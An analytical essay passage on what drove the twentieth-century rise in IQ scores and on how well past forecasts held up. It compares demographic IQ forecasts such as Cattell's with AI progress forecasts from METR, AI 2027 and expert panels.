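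American children's average blood lead fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to about 2 around 2000. Lanphear and colleagues' fitted curve implies that this drop raised IQ by about 5 points. That would be a large part of the American Flynn effect over those years, but much of it was a recovery from earlier losses. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that losses peaked at nearly 6 points among Americans born in the late 1960s, when cars burned large amounts of leaded petrol. IQ scores had been rising for decades while exposure to petrol lead increased, so lead must have slowed the rise in those years.

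Removing lead can also raise scores only so far, because blood lead can't fall below zero. It doesn't help explain the recent declines either. Norwegian scores began to fall with men born after 1975, and children's exposure to lead from petrol was falling in Western Europe during much of the period that followed. If lower exposure raised scores in Norway, some other change lowered them by more.

### The hypothesis of genetic decline

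Some researchers think that falling scores reveal a genetic decline. In the simplest form of the argument, people with genes for higher ability have fewer children, so those genes become rarer. In this account, better schools and nutrition hid the loss for most of the twentieth century, and it became visible when their benefits ran out. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions this as Dutton and Lynn's possible explanation for Finland, where conscripts' scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell.

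The mechanism is sound in principle, and its size follows from a standard formula:

genetic change per generation = heritability × gap between parents and their whole generation

The formula counts each parent once per child. If the parents' average score, weighted this way, is 1 point below their generation's average and heritability is 0.5, the genetic level falls by 0.5 points per generation. With 30-year generations, this is about 0.17 points a decade.

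The best direct measurement of genetic selection comes from Iceland. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong and colleagues (2017) calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants linked to longer education. Among 109,120 Icelanders, people with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations a decade. The researchers estimated that this equals a loss of about 0.04 IQ points a decade, or up to 0.3 after allowing for genetic effects that the score doesn't capture.

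This is evidence of selection, but the larger figure depends on several assumptions. The score predicts education, which also depends on traits other than intelligence. Part of its predictive power comes from the homes that educated parents provide rather than the child's own genes. Fertility patterns also differ between countries and sexes. Bratsberg found no sign in the Norwegian records that men or women of lower ability were having more children, and men of lower ability had fewer.

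The highest Icelandic estimate of genetic decline, 0.3 points a decade, is about a ninth of the average rate at which scores rose during the twentieth century, and far too slow to explain most reported declines. German students' scores fell by about 5 points between 2012 and 2022, more than fifteen times as fast. In Denmark, however, scores fell by only about 0.3 points across the birth years of the 1990s if we exclude the drop that coincided with the move to computers. That matches the highest Icelandic estimate, so the Danish averages alone can't rule out a genetic decline.

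The timing is also a problem, because differences in fertility act over generations and can't turn a rise into a fall within a few years. If the environmental gains stopped, as supporters can argue, scores should fall only at the slow genetic rate. Comparing Norwegian brothers tests the hypothesis more directly, and Bratsberg considers any genetic effect in those data negligible. But a genetic decline at the Icelandic rate would be less than 1 point across the 30 birth years, so it might be hard to detect.

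Michael Woodley argues that general intelligence (*g*) has been declining for genetic reasons while environmental improvements raised narrower skills, so total scores could rise even as *g* fell. His best-known evidence is reaction time, which correlates with *g*. In *Were the Victorians cleverer than us?* (2013), Woodley, te Nijenhuis and Murphy compared 14 studies conducted between 1889 and 2004. They concluded that reactions had slowed and that *g* had fallen by 1.23 IQ points a decade, or 14 points since Victorian times.

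A trend in reaction times has the same weaknesses as one in test scores. The early studies used different instruments, and an instrument error of a few hundredths of a second would change the result. The Victorians who volunteered for such measurements were not a random sample. The claimed rate is four times the highest Icelandic estimate, so even a real slowing would need a cause other than fertility.

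Woodley also relies on the negative correlation between gains and *g* loadings, which can't show whether *g* changed. *What is g?* (Dickens, 2016) describes a model in which ability and environment affect each other separately for each skill, so important gains over time need not follow the loadings, even though differences between people do. If supporters attribute every gain to narrow skills and every loss to *g*, no set of test scores could count against their claim. To test it, they would need a measure of *g* that is invariant over several decades.

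### How much of the rise these causes explain

Suppose average schooling rose by six years in the century when IQ scores rose by about 28 points. If each extra year of schooling raises IQ by 2.1 points, the six years would add about 12 points. They would add about 7 points using the lowest estimate for adults, 1.2 points per year, and about 22 using the Norwegian estimate of 3.7.

| Cause | Rough contribution over the century | What it predicts now |
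|---|---|---|
| Longer schooling | 7 to 22 points | Plateau once schooling stops getting longer |
| Iodised salt | 3.5 points in the United States, less where few people were deficient | Plateau, or a fall if people stop using it |
| Lead | Loss until about 1970, then recovery | Small further gains, then a plateau |
| Fertility differences | Loss of 0.4 to 3 points | Slow fall |

These causes account for roughly half of the rise using the middle estimate for schooling, and for about 8 to 25 points using the lowest and highest estimates. These totals are rough because the estimates come from different countries and the effects may overlap. The rest of the rise could come from better general nutrition, fewer infections, smaller families or growing familiarity with abstract puzzles.

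The social multiplier could make this total much larger. Comparing municipalities or birth dates measures what a person gains from more schooling, but mostly misses what everyone gains when the whole country becomes better educated. With b at 0.5 and c at 0.3, a lasting improvement raises a person's score by twice its direct effect if only that person gets it, and by five times if everyone does. The 12 points from schooling would then become 30, more than the entire Flynn effect. Because nobody has a reliable estimate of c, schooling could account for anywhere from a quarter of the rise to all of it.

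This uncertainty matters less for the forecast. Explanations based on schooling, iodine and lead all predict a plateau in rich countries, where most of the possible gains have already happened. If the social multiplier is strong, scores may keep rising slowly for some time after these conditions stop improving. Renewed growth is most likely where many children still leave school early, lack iodine or grow up exposed to lead, so the average across all countries could keep rising while scores in Northern Europe stay flat.

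None of these causes would produce a rapid fall, unless schooling gets shorter or worse. Fertility differences at the highest Icelandic rate would lower scores by 1.5 points in fifty years. If the steeper declines are real, their cause must have begun recently and must affect brothers in the same family differently. Less reading for pleasure and more time on phones, which the OECD suggests as causes of the fall in PISA scores, would fit that description. But both changes spread to nearly all teenagers within a few years, so researchers have few unaffected teenagers to compare with the rest.

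## How past forecasts of intelligence have fared

People have forecast the intelligence of whole populations since at least the 1930s, so some of those forecasts are old enough to check. Forecasts of AI progress are much more recent, but AI has advanced so quickly that several already look like underestimates or overestimates.

### Scoring a forecast

A checkable forecast specifies a measure, a date and a range, all of which are missing from "National intelligence will decline." Anyone with the test results can score a forecast such as "There is an 80% chance that Scottish 11-year-olds will average between 32 and 34 on this test in 1947."

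For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, forecasters who honestly report 80% average 0.16, while those who exaggerate to 100% average a worse 0.20.

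For ranges, a common rule adds a penalty for missing:

score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the result misses it

Here α is the chance the forecaster accepted that the outcome would fall outside the range, which is 0.2 for an 80% range. Suppose the average IQ turns out to be 103. A forecast of 98 to 102 scores 4 + 10 × 1 = 14, and a forecast of 94 to 106 scores 12. The wider range has the better score here, but the narrower one would have done better if the average had been 101.

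Many of the best-known forecasts give only a single number. Analysts can still measure its error against that of a simple alternative, such as predicting no change.

### Cattell and the Scottish surveys

In the 1930s, many educated people in Britain expected national intelligence to fall. The psychologist Raymond Cattell did extensive fieldwork on the question with the support of the Eugenics Society and published it as *The Fight for Our National Intelligence* (1937). According to an article in The Spectator (1937), he based his forecast on the premises that people with lower test scores have more children and that ability is largely inherited. The article warned that the number of people then classed as borderline "feeble-minded" would grow by about 25%.

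Cattell expected a fall of 1 IQ point and went back to the same areas and schools 13 years later to check. In *Intelligence and National Achievement*, Cattell (1983) recalls that he found no fall. He thought the war and the migration of workers had made the period too unusual for firm conclusions.

Scotland provided better evidence because it gave nearly every child of one age the same test in two surveys. The first, in 1932, covered children born in 1921, and the second, on 4 June 1947, tested 70,805 children born in 1936. Godfrey Thomson, who chaired the second survey, had called the difference in birth rates the most important social problem of the day (Deary 2013, *An intelligent Scotland*). The average score rose from 34.5 to 36.7 out of 76, although the organisers had feared a fall (Lothian Birth Cohorts, *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947*).

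If the standard deviation was about 15.5 raw points, the rise equals about 2 IQ points. Cattell's rate implies a fall of just over 1 point in those 15 years, so his forecast was off by more than 3 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by about 2.

Cattell was wrong partly because he projected a single cause and left out everything else that was changing. The Scottish result shows that something else raised scores by more than any genetic decline lowered them, though such a decline may still have occurred. At the highest rate that researchers have estimated for Iceland, it would have lowered scores by less than half a point between the two surveys.

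His calculation may also have exaggerated the difference in birth rates, because testing schoolchildren misses adults who have no children. Higgins, Reed and Reed made this point in *Intelligence and Family Size* (1962). Suppose that, of 100 low-scoring adults, 60 have four children each and 40 have none, while of 100 high-scoring adults, 80 have three each and 20 have none. Both groups have 240 children. A researcher who tests only schoolchildren will find four children per family among the low scorers and three among the high scorers, and wrongly conclude that low scorers are having more children.

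Children in 1947 may have been more used to tests. If ability really fell by 1 point, familiarity would have had to add about 3 points to produce the 2-point rise in scores, which is possible. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence against a forecast of falling scores than against a forecast of falling ability.

### An American forecast that nobody can check

Rindermann and Pichelmann, in *Future Cognitive Ability* (2015), projected the average IQ of Americans to 2060. They used NAEP's long-term reading and mathematics scores for 17-year-olds, the age group closest to the future workforce, and converted them to an IQ scale on which white pupils of 1978–1980 average 100. They fitted a straight line to each of four ethnic groups and weighted the groups by census projections:

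average in year y = sum over groups of share in year y × (score in 2012 + slope × (y − 2012))

The groups' weights strongly affect the overall average. Between 1978–1980 and 2012, the four groups gained between 2.3 and 9.7 points, but the overall average rose by only 1.6 because groups with lower averages had become a larger share of pupils, a composition effect.

| Projected average | Trend since 1978–1980 | Trend since 1992 |
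|---|---|---|
| 2012 (starting value) | 99.50 | 99.50 |
| 2025 | 100.31 | 99.86 |
| 2060 | 103.17 | 101.66 |
| 2060, all groups at the slowest group's rate | 100.36 | 98.40 |
| 2060, all groups at the fastest group's rate | 106.14 | 107.71 |

Rindermann and Pichelmann call the first column optimistic and the second pessimistic, but the highest figure is in the pessimistic column because the fastest group's scores had risen more steeply since 1992. They attach no probabilities to these values, so nobody can score the spread from 98 to 108 as a forecast range. They also didn't assume a particular cause. They considered extending past trends and adding demographic projections the best possible method until researchers knew more about what drives ability.

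They then multiplied the projected gains of 2.16 and 3.68 IQ points by $810, the difference in yearly income per person associated with one IQ point across countries. This gave a projected income gain of $1,750 to $2,981 per person per year. A relation among countries at one time may not hold for one country over time, so the income forecast is less reliable than the IQ forecast it depends on.

NAEP has not tested 17-year-olds on the long-term survey since 2012. Its governing board postponed later runs for lack of money, and one scheduled for March 2020 coincided with the school closures. The Trump administration cancelled the next a month before it was due to start in March 2025 (Blad 2025, *Trump Admin. Abruptly Cancels National Exam for High Schoolers*). The board has since deferred the whole long-term survey until 2033, according to Youth Today. The board restored some other tests in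 May 2026 (K-12 Dive 2026), so the schedule may change again. On the current schedule, the first check will come at least 21 years after the last data point, if the 2033 survey includes 17-year-olds.

The nearest substitute is the main NAEP survey of twelfth-graders, where scores fell instead of rising as forecast. NAEP's *Lower average reading score in 2024 reflected in score declines* puts the 2024 reading average 3 points below 2019 and 10 below 1992. Weak readers account for most of the decline since 1992. The 10th percentile fell by 24 points and the 75th by 2, with no significant fall at the 90th. NAEP also reports mathematics scores 3 points below both 2019 and 2005. If the standard deviation in reading is about 40 points, a 3-point fall equals roughly 1 IQ point, whereas the forecast was a rise of 0.4 to 0.8 IQ points between 2012 and 2025.

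That isn't conclusive, because NAEP warns against comparing the two surveys directly. They use different questions, and one samples by grade, the other by age. The long-term survey did test younger children in 2025. *New test results show growth for 9 year olds*, from the think tank American Experiment, reports that 9-year-olds' scores had risen since 2022 but were still below their 2012 peak, while 13-year-olds' scores had stagnated. These results don't look like the projected rise, but Rindermann and Pichelmann chose 17-year-olds because trends at younger ages may not last.

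Even if NAEP had tested 17-year-olds in 2025, the results could hardly have distinguished the two models, because their predictions for that year differ by 0.45 points and the sampling error of each survey is probably close to that. The choice of weights matters more. The starting value of 99.50 is weighted by the ethnic make-up of the whole population, while the pupils who took the test in 2012 averaged 98.88. Comparing a 2025 pupil average with the projection without adjusting for this difference would introduce an error of 0.62 points, which is larger than the entire rise that the pessimistic model predicts by then.

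### Thirty years of Nordic losses

Flynn and Shayer (2018, first published online in 2017) estimated in *IQ decline and Piaget* that Nordic losses after 1995 average 6.85 IQ points when projected over thirty years, or 2.3 points a decade. The figure is perhaps better read as a rate per generation than as a firm prediction, though readers can easily take it for a prediction.

The newer Danish data don't show losses at that rate. Leaving aside the drop when the army moved its test to computers, Hegelund and colleagues found that scores fell by 0.4 points between men born in 1990 and those born in 1991, and stagnated among those born from 1992 to 2000. At Flynn and Shayer's rate, scores would have fallen by about 1.8 points from the 1992 to the 2000 birth year.

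Hegelund (2021) concludes that Danish scores didn't change systematically in the last decade, but that a fall is possible because men who would score low seem more likely to be exempt from the test. The share of men whom the army excused on health grounds before the test rose from 13% of those born in 1987 to around 20% of the youngest.

By a rough calculation, the exemptions can probably explain only part of this. If the extra 7% of men would have scored D points below the 80% who still take the test, leaving them out raises the average by 7/87 of D, or about 0.08 × D. To offset a fall of 1.8 points, D would have to be about 22 points, more than twice the standard deviation among the youngest men. A more plausible gap of 10 points would offset a fall of 0.8 points. Danish scores may well have kept falling, but probably at less than half the projected rate.

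Norway's records can't test a forecast as cleanly. Its army examined nearly all young men until 2008, then began to filter some out and to include women, according to a summary of the study by Nordmo and colleagues. A projection from the earlier records would therefore describe a different group from the one tested later.

Flynn and Shayer also reported that the United States had kept up its historic gain of 0.3 points a year through 2014. That is hard to reconcile with the difference of only 1.9 points between the norms of the last two adult Wechsler tests. At 0.3 points a year, scores would have risen that much by 2014, which implies no further gain over the following nine years, unless the change in subtests hid some of the gain.

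A forecast that assumed a slowdown did better. Russell's unadjusted results of 2007 implied that American gains would end by about 2024. A steady decline from 3 points a decade in 2007 to zero in 2024 would average 1.5 points a decade, close to the measured 1.2. His adjusted date of 2004 looks too early.

### Cohort gains against ageing

Skirbekk, Stonawski and colleagues projected in *The Flynn effect and population aging* (2013) that the average performance of older adults in England would improve until 2042, despite population ageing, if gains between generations continued. Older people do worse on tests of memory and verbal fluency, but each generation had been reaching old age with higher scores than the last.

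Suppose scores fall by 0.3 IQ points with each year of age, and the average age of the over-50s rises by three years over three decades. Ageing would then lower their average score by 0.9 points. Gains between generations of 1.5 points a decade would add 4.5 points over the same period, so the average would still rise. It would fall only if those gains dropped below 0.3 points a decade.

Data from continental Europe partly fit the forecast so far. The study by Andrzejewski and colleagues covered 22 countries, according to SHARE's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*. It found large gains in verbal fluency, one of the abilities in the English projection, but not in arithmetic.

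The later years of the projection are more doubtful, but forecasters can check them against existing test scores. Everyone who will be over 50 in 2042 was born by 1992, and armies and schools tested many of them decades ago. In Norway and Denmark, scores peaked among men born between 1975 and 1980, who reach 50 between 2025 and 2030. If England followed a similar path, and if differences at 18 persist into old age, the gains among people entering their fifties should fade from about now, though later-born people will keep replacing earlier generations in the over-50 group for some time. A forecast based only on people already over 50 would miss this slowdown.

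### METR's seven-month doubling

METR made its best-known forecast in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The length of tasks that AI systems could complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR extended this trend and expected that, between late 2028 and early 2031, AI systems would become able to complete tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. It also noted that growth might already have sped up in 2024.

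The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about one hour. With a seven-month doubling time, that would grow to about three hours in eleven months. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours, or 6.3 hours after the rough conversion to the old task suite. The central forecast was too low by a factor of two to four within a year.

The seven-month figure is an average over six years. Progress sped up in the last of those years, but too recently for METR to be sure of the change.

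The date forecast for month-long tasks has not arrived yet. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 more doublings, which would end in spring 2027 at four months per doubling. Even at seven months per doubling, they would end in spring 2028, before METR's range begins. On the old suite, however, starting from 6.3 hours and returning to seven months per doubling would give late 2028, just inside the range. Whether METR's forecast turns out right could therefore depend on which suite the grader uses.

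### AI 2027

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. A group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published this scenario in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate AI research and overtake people within three years. Unlike most scenarios, it includes numbers that readers can check.

Early in 2026, the group's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It judged that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on track. The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. If everything ran at 65% of the predicted pace, this would slip to about March 2028. The 65% figure averages very different measures, so it depends on which ones are included. The organisation was also grading its own work,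 though it had little reason to exaggerate how far progress had fallen behind its predictions.

One of the misses shows how a flawed test can make a forecast fail. The scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best reported score was still 74.9% in August. Faulty problems in the benchmark probably limited any model without inside knowledge of it to about 84%, just below the forecast. The prediction was wrong, but the shortfall overstates how far AI's programming ability lagged behind the scenario.

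In the same year, METR's forecast of AI progress was too slow and that of *AI 2027* was too fast. These results are compatible because the forecasts used different measures and *AI 2027* started from a much steeper trend line. A forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale might have been more accurate than either, though this is a judgment made in hindsight.

### Panels of experts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament with AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. For example, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

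On four AI benchmarks in the same tournament, the experts gave an average probability of about a quarter to what happened, and the superforecasters gave less than 10%. These errors are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be, because the same surge in language models raised all four benchmarks, and anyone who missed it was bound to get all of them wrong. Still, the superforecasters did worst despite having the best general record, presumably because they were in the habit of expecting little change, which works well in politics but not in a field whose inputs were doubling.

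The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it judges from recent benchmark results that the median panellist is again substantially underestimating progress. Some of the forecasts it judges are not yet due, so it could turn out to be wrong about them if progress slows.

### Moving dates

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet, so people look at how the predicted dates change. The forecasting site Metaculus combines its users' predictions. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for a weak version of AGI and October 2032 for a stronger one. After the earlier sharp drop,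 the date for the stronger version therefore seems to have moved slightly later while benchmark scores were climbing steeply.

The median forecast date for AGI can move later even if forecasters have not become more pessimistic. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance of AGI arriving each year. The median date is then 6.6 years away. If a year passes without AGI and they still think the chance is 10% a year, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the forecast date is now a year later.

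Large movements in one direction are more informative, because a forecaster who expects to give an event 40% next year should give it 40% now. Anyone whose probabilities keep rising predictably has been too slow to take in the evidence. The repeated shift towards earlier dates weakly suggests that the older forecasts were too cautious, but a run of real surprises would look the same, and there is only one history to examine.

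Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved the same way, but these methods are not independent. The people who answer surveys and bet on markets read the same news and often the same models. The agreement between methods therefore strengthens the signal less than Sarma and colleagues think.

The wording of a question can also affect a forecast more than the evidence does. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116, down from 2164. These two medians are 69 years apart, although the questions are closely related. Even different wordings of the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so it helps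 to check that two medians answer the same question before comparing them.

### How error grows with the horizon

Cattell and METR both got the rate of change wrong, though Cattell also had the wrong sign. The damage from a wrong rate depends on how long it runs and on whether growth compounds. Take a forecaster who thinks that IQ scores rise by 2 to 4 points a decade, and another who thinks that AI time horizons double every four to seven months:

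| Horizon | Rise in IQ | Growth in time horizon | Highest divided by lowest time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.4 to 0.8 points | 11-fold to 64-fold | 6 |
| 10 years | 2 to 4 points | 140,000-fold to 1.1 billion-fold | 7,400 |
| 30 years | 6 to 12 points | beyond any meaningful task length | 400 billion |

The IQ forecast is still useful after thirty years if its range of rates was right, while the AI forecast is useful for two years and nearly useless after ten. Both ranges widen in proportion to time, but the AI range is measured in doublings, so the ratio of its high estimate to its low one grows exponentially.

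Averages also become misleading. If the two doubling times are equally likely, the average growth over ten years is about 540 million-fold, which is half the growth in the fast case because the slow case adds almost nothing. A range of doublings, here 17 to 30, is a better way to state such a forecast.

One advantage of fast growth is that forecasting mistakes show up sooner. The difference between two sets of IQ norms has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, as in the Wechsler comparison, so it takes about 13 years to tell a gain of 3 points a decade from a gain of 2. A single estimate of an AI model's time horizon is typically off by a factor of 1.4. If these errors are independent, a similar calculation shows that it takes about 13 months to tell a doubling time of four months from one of seven.

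Forecasters of AI can therefore learn from their errors many times in a career, while Cattell could test his forecast only once, and a war interfered. But AI tests also stop being useful sooner than tests of people. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months, so a five-year forecast of its scores would have extended almost four years past the end of the test. METR's suite stopped giving reliable values at 16 hours, about a tenth of the length of the month-long tasks in METR's own forecast. NAEP's test for 17-year-olds ended because the people in charge wanted to spend the money on other things, not because scores were near the ceiling.
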